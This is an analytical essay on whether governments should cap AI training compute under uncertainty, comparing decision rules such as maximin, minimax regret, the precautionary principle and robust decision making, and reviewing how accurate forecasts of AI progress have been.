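Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development and is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*, thinks that arguments from option value prove too much. In a February 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he replied to the claim that delaying AI keeps options open by saying that the same heuristic would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution. Another forum user, Emre Kaplan, answered that AI will probably change the world irreversibly and that researchers can still learn about it beforehand. Barnett responded that all actions, especially large ones, are irreversible in a sense, so Kaplan's argument seemed to imply that people should generally delay large changes.

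*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) argues that there seems to be no historical case in which general caution before a momentous change clearly proved right. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. The paper adds that caution across a whole society is not a neutral starting point, since it usually requires coercion.

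Barnett is right to reject a general rule of delaying every large change, which would have prolonged mass poverty, probably for very little benefit. The case for a cap doesn't depend on that rule, but it does require a large, permanent harm that delay could prevent, a good chance of learning about that harm without the technology, and a good chance of repealing the cap afterwards.

Delaying the industrial revolution would have failed at least the second of these tests. The revolution's most lasting harm was probably global warming, but a pause in 1780 would have taught people almost nothing about it, because the necessary science did not exist. Svante Arrhenius did not calculate how carbon dioxide affects the earth's temperature until 1896. In the worked example, waiting without learning is worse than proceeding, so by the same reasoning Britain should have gone ahead. Many of the other dangers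 were local. Boiler explosions killed people nearby, but engineers could then build safer boilers.

Michael_PJ, a commenter in the 2024 discussion, replied similarly. He doubted that people could have used any information gained by delaying industrialisation, but thought delay might have been right if they could have. He also pointed out that a good outcome does not show that caution was the wrong attitude beforehand.

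This answers the objection to the method, but it does not show that AI passes the tests. Matthew Barnett thinks it fails them, because he considers extinction from AI very unlikely and doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. If AI becomes safer mainly through wide use, we would learn little from a pause, and the case for a cap would fail for the same reason as the case for a pause in 1780. But his comparison with aeroplanes is weaker for the worst risks, because engineers could learn from a crash and fix the design, while no one would be left to do so after extinction.

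Barnett accepts that the answer depends on the numbers. He would delay AI by a year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to reduce it by one. Kaplan, who puts much more weight on the long run, thinks a 2% better chance of an excellent future matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the billions of lives that faster progress might save, because so many people could live in the future. Barnett replies that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over such long periods, and that AI systems which replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own.

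Even for those who accept Bostrom's reasoning, it supports only a cap that somebody will eventually lift. If the long-run future depends on the technology, a permanent ban could lose as much as a catastrophe would. G is then as large as L, D is tiny compared with both, and the break-even danger is close to (1 − q)/(2 − q). To justify the cap, the danger must be at least about 1% if the chance of repeal is 99%, 9% if it is 90%, and 33% if it is 50%. Even a small yearly chance of repeal adds up over centuries, so an ordinary law might well pass this test, but a worldwide ban might not if its enforcers could silence anyone who wanted to end it.

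## How should one choose when nobody can agree on the probabilities?

The break-even rule needs the probabilities of danger and of repeal, and people disagree widely about both. If one adviser puts the danger at 1% and another at 20%, a legislator has no obvious number to use. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities, or only a range of them. Some planners instead look for policies that turn out tolerably well whichever adviser is right.

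### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that maximin requires people only to rank the results. For minimax regret, they must also say how much better one result is than another.

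Here are both rules applied to the worked example, with a permanent ban added and a cap that the government is certain to lift if the news is good.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cap, lifted on good news | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin rules out proceeding. The ban and the cap tie, with the same worst result, but the cap is the better choice because it is never worse than the ban and does better if the technology is safe. Minimax regret selects the cap because it has the smallest maximum regret. Capping a safe technology falls 10 short of the best option, banning it falls 100 short, and proceeding with a dangerous one falls 1,000 short.

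Neither rule requires an estimate of the danger, which is also their main weakness. Both reject proceeding even if the danger is one in a million, when the expected harm is 0.001 and the loss from delay is 10. Minimax regret also leaves out the chance of repeal. If the legislature might never lift the cap, the cap's largest regret rises to 100, still far below 1,000. The rule therefore ranks the cap above proceeding however unlikely repeal is, whereas the expected-value calculation did so only if the chance of repeal was above 53%.

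Maximin and minimax regret can conflict when a precaution might not work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that a chemical might save. Some scientists think the chemical will save it, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's side effects as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment.

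A compute cap in a single country resembles Hansson's chemical. If a foreign developer might build the dangerous system anyway, the worst case under the cap is a catastrophe plus the cost of the cap. Maximin, supposedly the cautious rule, then favours proceeding without the cap.

### When lacking the technology is the catastrophe

Maximin ruled out proceeding in the first table because only proceeding could end in catastrophe. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the technology is safe and a disaster will happen without it, such as a pandemic that only a new kind of vaccine can stop. That disaster also does harm worth 1,000.

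| Choice | Safe | Dangerous | Safe and needed | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |
| Cap, lifted in time | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Cap, lifted too late | 90 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |

The worst result is now the same for proceeding and banning, so maximin ranks them equally. A cap is still best under both rules if the government lifts it in time. If the government would lift it too late, every option has a worst result of −1,000, and maximin ranks all of them equally.

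Minimax regret then narrowly favours proceeding, which has a maximum regret of 1,000, against 1,100 for restricting. If the dangerous technology did harm worth 1,200 instead of 1,000, the rule would favour restricting it. A choice between two catastrophes shouldn't depend on such a small difference between two guesses, so the government has to ask which catastrophe is more likely. AI policy faces this difficulty because Amodei and others fear the opposite disaster, in which authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

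### Using a range of estimates

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can often give a range. A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the cost.

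The choice is harder when different estimates favour different options. Suppose the advisers' estimates of the danger in the worked example range from 0.5% to 10%. Proceeding is worth 94.5 on the lowest estimate and −10 on the highest, while a cap that the government is certain to lift is worth 89.6 and 81 respectively.

One rule, maxmin expected utility, compares options by their least favourable estimates. The cap is then the better choice, at 81 against −10 for proceeding. A milder rule, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst values. The government should then proceed only if it puts at least about 95% of the weight on the best values. If the chance of repeal is only 50%, the cap is worth half as much, and the weight needed to justify proceeding falls to just over 50%. A pessimist and an optimist could then reasonably choose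 differently.

To use these rules, the advisers have to decide how pessimistic to be and whose estimates to include, and they may disagree about both. If they dropped every estimate above 0.9%, even maxmin expected utility would favour proceeding, by 90.1 to 89.2.

Some people give bad outcomes extra weight because they dislike not knowing the odds, while others think very bad outcomes deserve it even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that concern about bad outcomes is the better foundation for precaution. If that is right, some people would still favour a cap even if every forecaster agreed on the danger.

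### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The weak version, which Gollier and colleagues examined, appears in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, uncertainty is only ruled out as an excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures". The strong version, from scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Supporters of the principle often cite asbestos, which people kept using for decades because nobody had conclusively proved that it caused lung disease.

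Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. In the three-state table, for example, both proceeding and banning might end in catastrophe. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature is benign, and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind.

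These biases do not always favour caution, however. People may also underrate a catastrophe that has never happened, because no example comes to mind.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He started from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances. Gardiner would use it when

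- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results; and
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

To show why these conditions matter, Gardiner imagined a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. His principle also avoids Sunstein's paralysis, because it applies only when some option guarantees an acceptable minimum. In the three-state table, neither proceeding nor a permanent ban guarantees one.

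Critics reply that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Sunstein points out that anyone would pay a trivial price to avoid a possible catastrophe, but real precautions are expensive. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so these cases give little guidance for harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle.

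The condition about gains is the most disputed one for AI. It plainly fails for Amodei, who hopes AI will improve medicine and reduce poverty, but Scher and colleagues could answer that no such gain can make up for extinction. A short cap comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban, because it would only delay the gains.

Steel answers the charge of paralysis with two tests. A precaution passes the consistency test if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. The version "ban whatever might cause a catastrophe" can't justify banning a vaccine technology, because the ban might itself cause a catastrophe. A version that required scientific evidence of catastrophe could justify the ban if there were such evidence against the technology but not against the ban. The efficiency test then selects the least burdensome of the precautions that pass.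 If a temporary cap and a permanent ban both pass and prevent the same harm, the government should choose the cap.

Steel's tests prevent the precautionary principle from contradicting itself, but they may also prevent it from recommending anything. If the evidence that a technology could be catastrophic is no better than the evidence that going without it could be, no version of the principle can consistently support a ban.

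In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) suggested that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This turns the argument from quasi-option value into a legal principle, so it has the same limits. He also proposed a companion principle, that regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible.

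In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions. His 2024 article recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much a government would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring a country $2 billion a year or lose it $10 million. Under maximin, the country would have to ban the technology, which would be absurd if it could easily afford the loss. Sunstein also warns that a society that spends heavily to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for serious hazards that are 90% likely.

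Past uses of worst-case reasoning are another reason to be careful with it. Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster used maximin to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he lists AI as a possible case.

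### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in their 2003 book, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. In conventional analysis, they start with a forecast and choose the policy that suits it best.

Analysts first ask the parties to a decision what they want, which policies they are considering and what they disagree about. They include every rival theory the parties hold about how the world works. They then use a computer to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without treating any one combination as the forecast. The analysts define failure, for example as a cost above some limit, and use statistical methods to find the conditions that the failures have in common. They redesign the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. The parties don't have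 to discuss how likely the remaining failures are until the end.

In a 2008 article, David Groves, Lempert and two colleagues applied the method to planning for water under climate change in the Inland Empire, a region of Southern California. Planners who use it can ask how dry the climate would have to become before a plan failed, and what would make the plan more resilient, without agreeing on how much rain will fall. The answer is often a plan that changes as new information arrives, for example by adding supplies when reserves run low.

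The same method works on a small scale for the cap, using four possible probabilities of danger (0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%) and four possible chances of repeal (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), and still assuming that the government will learn the truth. The cap does worse than proceeding in nine of the sixteen combinations: whenever the danger is 0.5%, when the danger is 2% and repeal is not certain, and when the danger is 5% and the chance of repeal is 50% or less. If better drafting could make repeal certain, the cap would do worse at only one of the four danger levels, 0.5%. People who disagree about the danger could therefore still agree that a cap should be easy to lift.

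The word "robust" can be misleading, however. *Robust Policy Strategies* (2021) distinguishes robust satisficing, which generally means seeking an acceptable result across many futures, from robust control, which means acting aggressively to limit the worst case. Proceeding does better than the cap in most of the sixteen combinations. But its largest regret is 91, compared with 72 for the cap, so a government that wanted to limit its worst-case regret would choose the cap.

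### Adaptive pathways

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, a related method for decisions that a government can take in stages. They assume that every policy has a sell-by date, after which it no longer meets its goals. Engineers may not know when the sea will have risen by half a metre, but they can work out which defences will be inadequate once it has.

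Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop working, and use several scenarios to find the earliest and latest dates when this could happen. They then work out which measures could follow which, and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with interchanges and dead ends. They choose a first step that keeps good routes open. Finally, they decide which signs to monitor and when to switch, allowing for the time the next measure takes to build.

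London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, designed its Thames Estuary 2100 plan for a rise in water levels of about 90 centimetres this century, but also examined rises of up to 2.7 metres. The agency can maintain and raise the existing defences while it monitors the sea level. It expects to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences are working by 2070.

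The sea rises slowly enough for a plan with a thirty-year lead time to work, but dangerous AI capabilities may arrive with less warning. An adaptive plan for AI would need a warning sign that reliably appears before the dangerous capability does, and a response that governments could carry out in the time between them. It would also have to rule out in advance steps that can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, while allowing a cap on training to be tightened or relaxed.

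### First proposals for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that governments and companies should test their AI plans against hundreds of plausible futures. AI companies have already set capability thresholds at which they will add safeguards, but these mostly concern what happens inside one company. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their responses to a set of emergencies in advance, so that officials could find gaps and conflicts. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When the players did not know where the disaster threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. An international cap on the size of training runs could face the same problem, because nobody knows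 how large a dangerous run would be.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, builds on OECD scenarios that carry no probabilities and wants rules that would remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. His framework includes regular reviews and automatic restrictions when certain capabilities or incidents appear. He warns that rules tied to a single input, such as the scale of training, are likely to be incomplete because developers now have other ways to improve their models. In robust decision making terms, he has identified futures in which a cap on training alone would fail. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) likewise recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it quickly.

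These works offer designs but no results yet. Mengesha's main contribution is the proposed registry, and Xavier says he has not tested his framework. A full analysis of AI policy by robust decision making would compare a cap, a slower pace and preparation without restriction across many combinations of assumptions. It would be well worth doing because it would show which disagreements affect the choice, even if nobody trusted the individual simulations.

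### Do these methods avoid probabilities?

All of these methods depend on which possibilities people include. Without a filter, somebody can imagine a catastrophe following from any policy. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that defenders of precaution therefore require feared outcomes to be plausible, which one of them calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". But as Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is making a judgement about its probability.

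The philosopher David Resnik offers a partial answer. He would count a threat as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as ones based on a known mechanism or a precedent, even if nobody can say how likely it is. This test works fairly well for deciding which threats to investigate, but it is less helpful when both imposing a cap and not imposing one pose plausible threats.

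Robust decision making has the same weakness if analysts simply count successes and failures. The cap did better than proceeding in seven of the sixteen combinations above. Replacing the lowest estimate of the danger, 0.5%, with 20% raises that number to eleven. Choosing which values to test therefore has much the same effect as assigning probabilities to them would.

The conditions under which the cap fails are more informative than the count, because they do not depend on which values the analysts tested. With a 75% chance of repeal, for instance, the cap is better if the danger is above about 3%. Advisers who put the danger at 4% and 20% can therefore agree on the cap without settling their dispute. They would have to settle it if their estimates fell on opposite sides of that threshold, such as 1% and 4%.

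Some economists deny that uncertainty without probabilities exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal what they believe. In the worked example, a government that cares only about expected value and proceeds instead of imposing a cap it was certain to lift is acting as if the danger were below 1%. Sunstein replies that one could infer such probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, and that those probabilities would not be a sound basis for policy. He is right that a choice is not evidence about the danger. But working out the probability that a choice implies is still useful, because a government that would not publicly defend an estimate below 1% should not adopt a policy that depends on one.

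## How good are forecasts of AI progress, and which errors matter?

Advisers can agree on a cap without agreeing on the danger if their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even threshold, but their agreement is useful only if the estimates are informative. Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI or superintelligence until one of them arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that people who do well on short-term, precise questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts resembled both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had failed. Forecasts on short-term, precise questions now have a record that can be examined.

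### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

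Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Language models also beat expectations on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The four errors were hardly separate, because anyone who misjudged how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four results wrong.

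The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. Over the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

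The forecasts of danger are the hardest for a government considering a cap to use. The specialists were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. A government can't settle the disagreement by trusting the most accurate forecasters either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

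### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts have also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so this result is limited evidence.

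Even people who expect fast AI progress can underestimate its pace. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten January 2026 predictions of what AI could do by the end of the year. By August, AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of schedule. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software confirmed. Progress in practical organisation was only about on schedule, and no AI had come close to planning a wedding unaided. The milestones had to be easy to specify, and the author admits that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

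Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a larger group of enthusiasts. Its 421 participants forecast around the start of 2025 where several measures would stand at the end of that year. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
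|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Research engineering (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

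The forecasters predicted most test scores well but were less accurate about what happened outside the tests. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. The rating is a company's judgement, not a measured harm, but it is closer to what a regulator needs to know than a mathematics score.

The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Their own assessment, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, the scenario predicted that the best score for fixing software faults would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the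 real figure was 74.5%. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%, after removing some of the older predictions.

The forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's group pushed its dates back during 2025. Then, in about three months, his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He was right to respond to new evidence, but a government could hardly rewrite a law every time such a forecast moved by a year and a half.

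### How error grows with the horizon

Other technologies allow a longer test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered the historical costs of 53 technologies. They put themselves at past dates, forecast the later costs using only the earlier ones, and measured the errors. Their basic model is a random walk with drift. If y_t is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

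y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

where μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock permanently shifts the path of costs, so shocks accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from past data, and any mistake in it counts again each year. If the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, and the shocks are independent, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

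K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. If K is 0.1, or roughly 10% a year, and there are twenty past changes to learn from, the typical error is about 11% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 1.9 after twenty. With only five past changes, which is closer to the number available for many measures of AI, the ten-year error rises to a factor of 1.7.

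Farmer and Lafond concluded that long-run cost trends are consistent enough to be useful for forecasting. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while coal showed no long-term trend and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. Using the record of all the technologies together, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Experts did much worse on American nuclear power, underestimating its costs by about a factor of three for several decades.

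A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with one that predicts costs from the total amount produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is a reason to be careful when AI forecasts agree. Kokotajlo became more confident in 2026 because three ways of extrapolating AI progress gave him nearly the same date. If all three depend on the same recent history, they could easily all be wrong together.

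Trend forecasting also requires past data on the quantity being forecast. Farmer and Lafond studied only unit costs. A government can extrapolate the price of computing in the same way, but not the harm a superintelligence would do, which has no past data.

### Where expectations stood in 2026

By late 2026, informed forecasts of human-level AI still ranged from a few years to several decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050,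 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, these figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date, 2047.

This question is easy to misread because it asks people to predict what a panel will think. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because it had framed a question of this type incorrectly.

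Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, lists three of their forecasts. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance by 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away.

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before. Definitions can't explain all of the spread, however, because Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data,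 still reach very different conclusions.

### Four things a cap depends on

To set a compute cap, a government has to estimate when AGI will arrive, how large a training run would produce a dangerous capability, how dangerous that capability would be, and how fast researchers will learn to make it safe. Errors in different estimates cause different faults in the cap.

| Forecast | Error in one direction | Error in the other direction |
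|---|---|---|
| When the capability arrives | Sooner than expected: the cap starts too late | Later than expected: the cap starts too early |
| Training scale it needs | Smaller than expected: the cap is too loose | Larger than expected: the cap is too tight |
| How dangerous it is | More than expected: the cap is too loose or too late | Less than expected: the cap is too tight or needless |
| How fast safety knowledge grows | Slower than expected: the cap ends too early | Faster than expected: the cap ends too late |

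The range of dates makes it very hard to time a cap. Suppose a government accepts LEAP's median of 2050 and starts its cap in 2045 to be safe. If AGI arrives in 2039, the cap starts six years too late. If it arrives in 2065, the cap will have been in force for twenty years before anyone could have built the AGI it was meant to prevent.

Forecasting what capability a given amount of computing power will yield may be even harder. The AI Futures Project says this accounts for most of its uncertainty about dates. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that no company's training run in 2025 was substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. If so, a cap on training runs set just above GPT-4.5's size would have stopped none of the year's progress, including the gold-medal performance in mathematics. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now expresses doubt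 that training compute can serve as a single measure of capability.

Estimates of danger vary most. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) points out that in the 2022 tournament, the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of extreme risk from AI differed by a factor of about 100. The estimated danger also depends on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked LEAP's panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

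That difference changes the decision in the worked example. At a 2% danger, the cap is worthwhile only if its chance of repeal is above about 88%, but at 10% it is worthwhile even if it is never repealed. So two advisers who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be may still disagree about the cap because they expect different rates of progress.

Forecasts of how soon researchers will be able to tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one have hardly any track record. The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey covered other topics, such as test scores, revenue and risk ratings. But the case for waiting depends on how soon researchers gain this ability. If the research in the worked example takes twice as long, the loss from delay rises from 10 to 20, and the chance of learning the truth needed to justify waiting rises from 19% to 38%.

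These errors can also have a common cause. If better algorithms make a capability arrive earlier than forecast, they probably also reduce the computing power it needs. A cap based on the old forecast would then take effect too late and be set too high.

### Do poor forecasts count for or against restriction?

Opponents of restriction can argue that a government that can't forecast a technology shouldn't limit it. Sarma and colleagues describe the harms of acting on speculation: rules that favour large companies over small ones, limits on defensive uses of AI, and an uncountable loss of research that nobody pursues. A cap that is too tight could prevent large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* links rapid progress to over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

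The argument is weaker than it seems, because a decision to proceed also relies on a forecast, and people who don't know how dangerous a technology is can't know that it is safe.

Supporters of restriction sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat ignorance itself as a reason for a ban. Suppose that in the worked example, half the experts put the danger at 0%, half put it at 10%, and the government trusts both equally. The average estimate is still 5%, so proceeding is still worth 45 on average, and a cap that brings certain knowledge is still worth 85.5 times its chance of repeal. For a government that cares about the average outcome, disagreement about the danger doesn't favour either side unless it changes the average estimate. Disagreement does make research that could settle the question more attractive, so it strengthens the case for a cap only if the government can learn during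 the cap and will act on what it learns.

By contrast, not knowing how much compute a dangerous capability needs makes a compute cap a worse policy tool. Suppose the capability needs between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with an equal chance for each of the three tenfold ranges. A cap at 10^27 would prevent it in a third of cases, a cap at 10^26 in two-thirds, and a cap at 10^25 in all of them. If developers knew that the capability needed at least 10^27, the government could get full protection while permitting runs a hundred times larger. With poor forecasts of scale, the government must choose between a loose cap that may fail and a tight one that blocks many harmless models.

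Koh and Sanguanmoo give the most careful argument that a regulator's ignorance justifies restriction. In their model, a developer learns privately whether a technology is harmful, wants to take it further than the regulator would, and can't undo research. The regulator does not know how the developer will learn, or whether learning is possible at all. The policy with the best guaranteed result imposes no extra charges on development up to a fixed limit, then stops it. A steadily rising tax could fail very badly, because a developer who sees no disaster may grow just confident enough to continue long after the regulator would have stopped.

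This argument supports a limit, but not a permanent ban. In the model, learning can continue below the limit, and when the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with the regulator's beliefs. A cap that a legislature can't loosen, or that applies to a quantity only weakly related to danger, would lack the features that make the limit a good policy.

### Resilience, or action before the warning?

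Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a different lesson from poor forecasts. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades. They want governments to reduce uncertainty, for example by funding research on risks and collecting incident reports, and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. They oppose attempts to restrict AI to a few organizations because they think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and could make society more fragile.

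The evidence that AI spreads slowly is mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Danish data showed little effect on the labour market through early 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that the combined revenue of the AI companies in the 2025 survey grew nearly fivefold in a year.

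Better information and stronger defences are worth having on almost any forecast, and a government can invest in them without giving up any later choice. The dispute is over whether they are enough. If a danger grows as people adopt AI, as fraud and unemployment probably would, governments can watch it develop and respond. But Sarma and colleagues describe another possibility, in which AI systems speed up AI research inside a laboratory and the most important advances happen before the public sees any of them. They therefore advise governments to prepare for several scenarios now, "rather than waiting for clarity that may arrive too late to act on". For security measures, they would assume the shorter plausible timelines.

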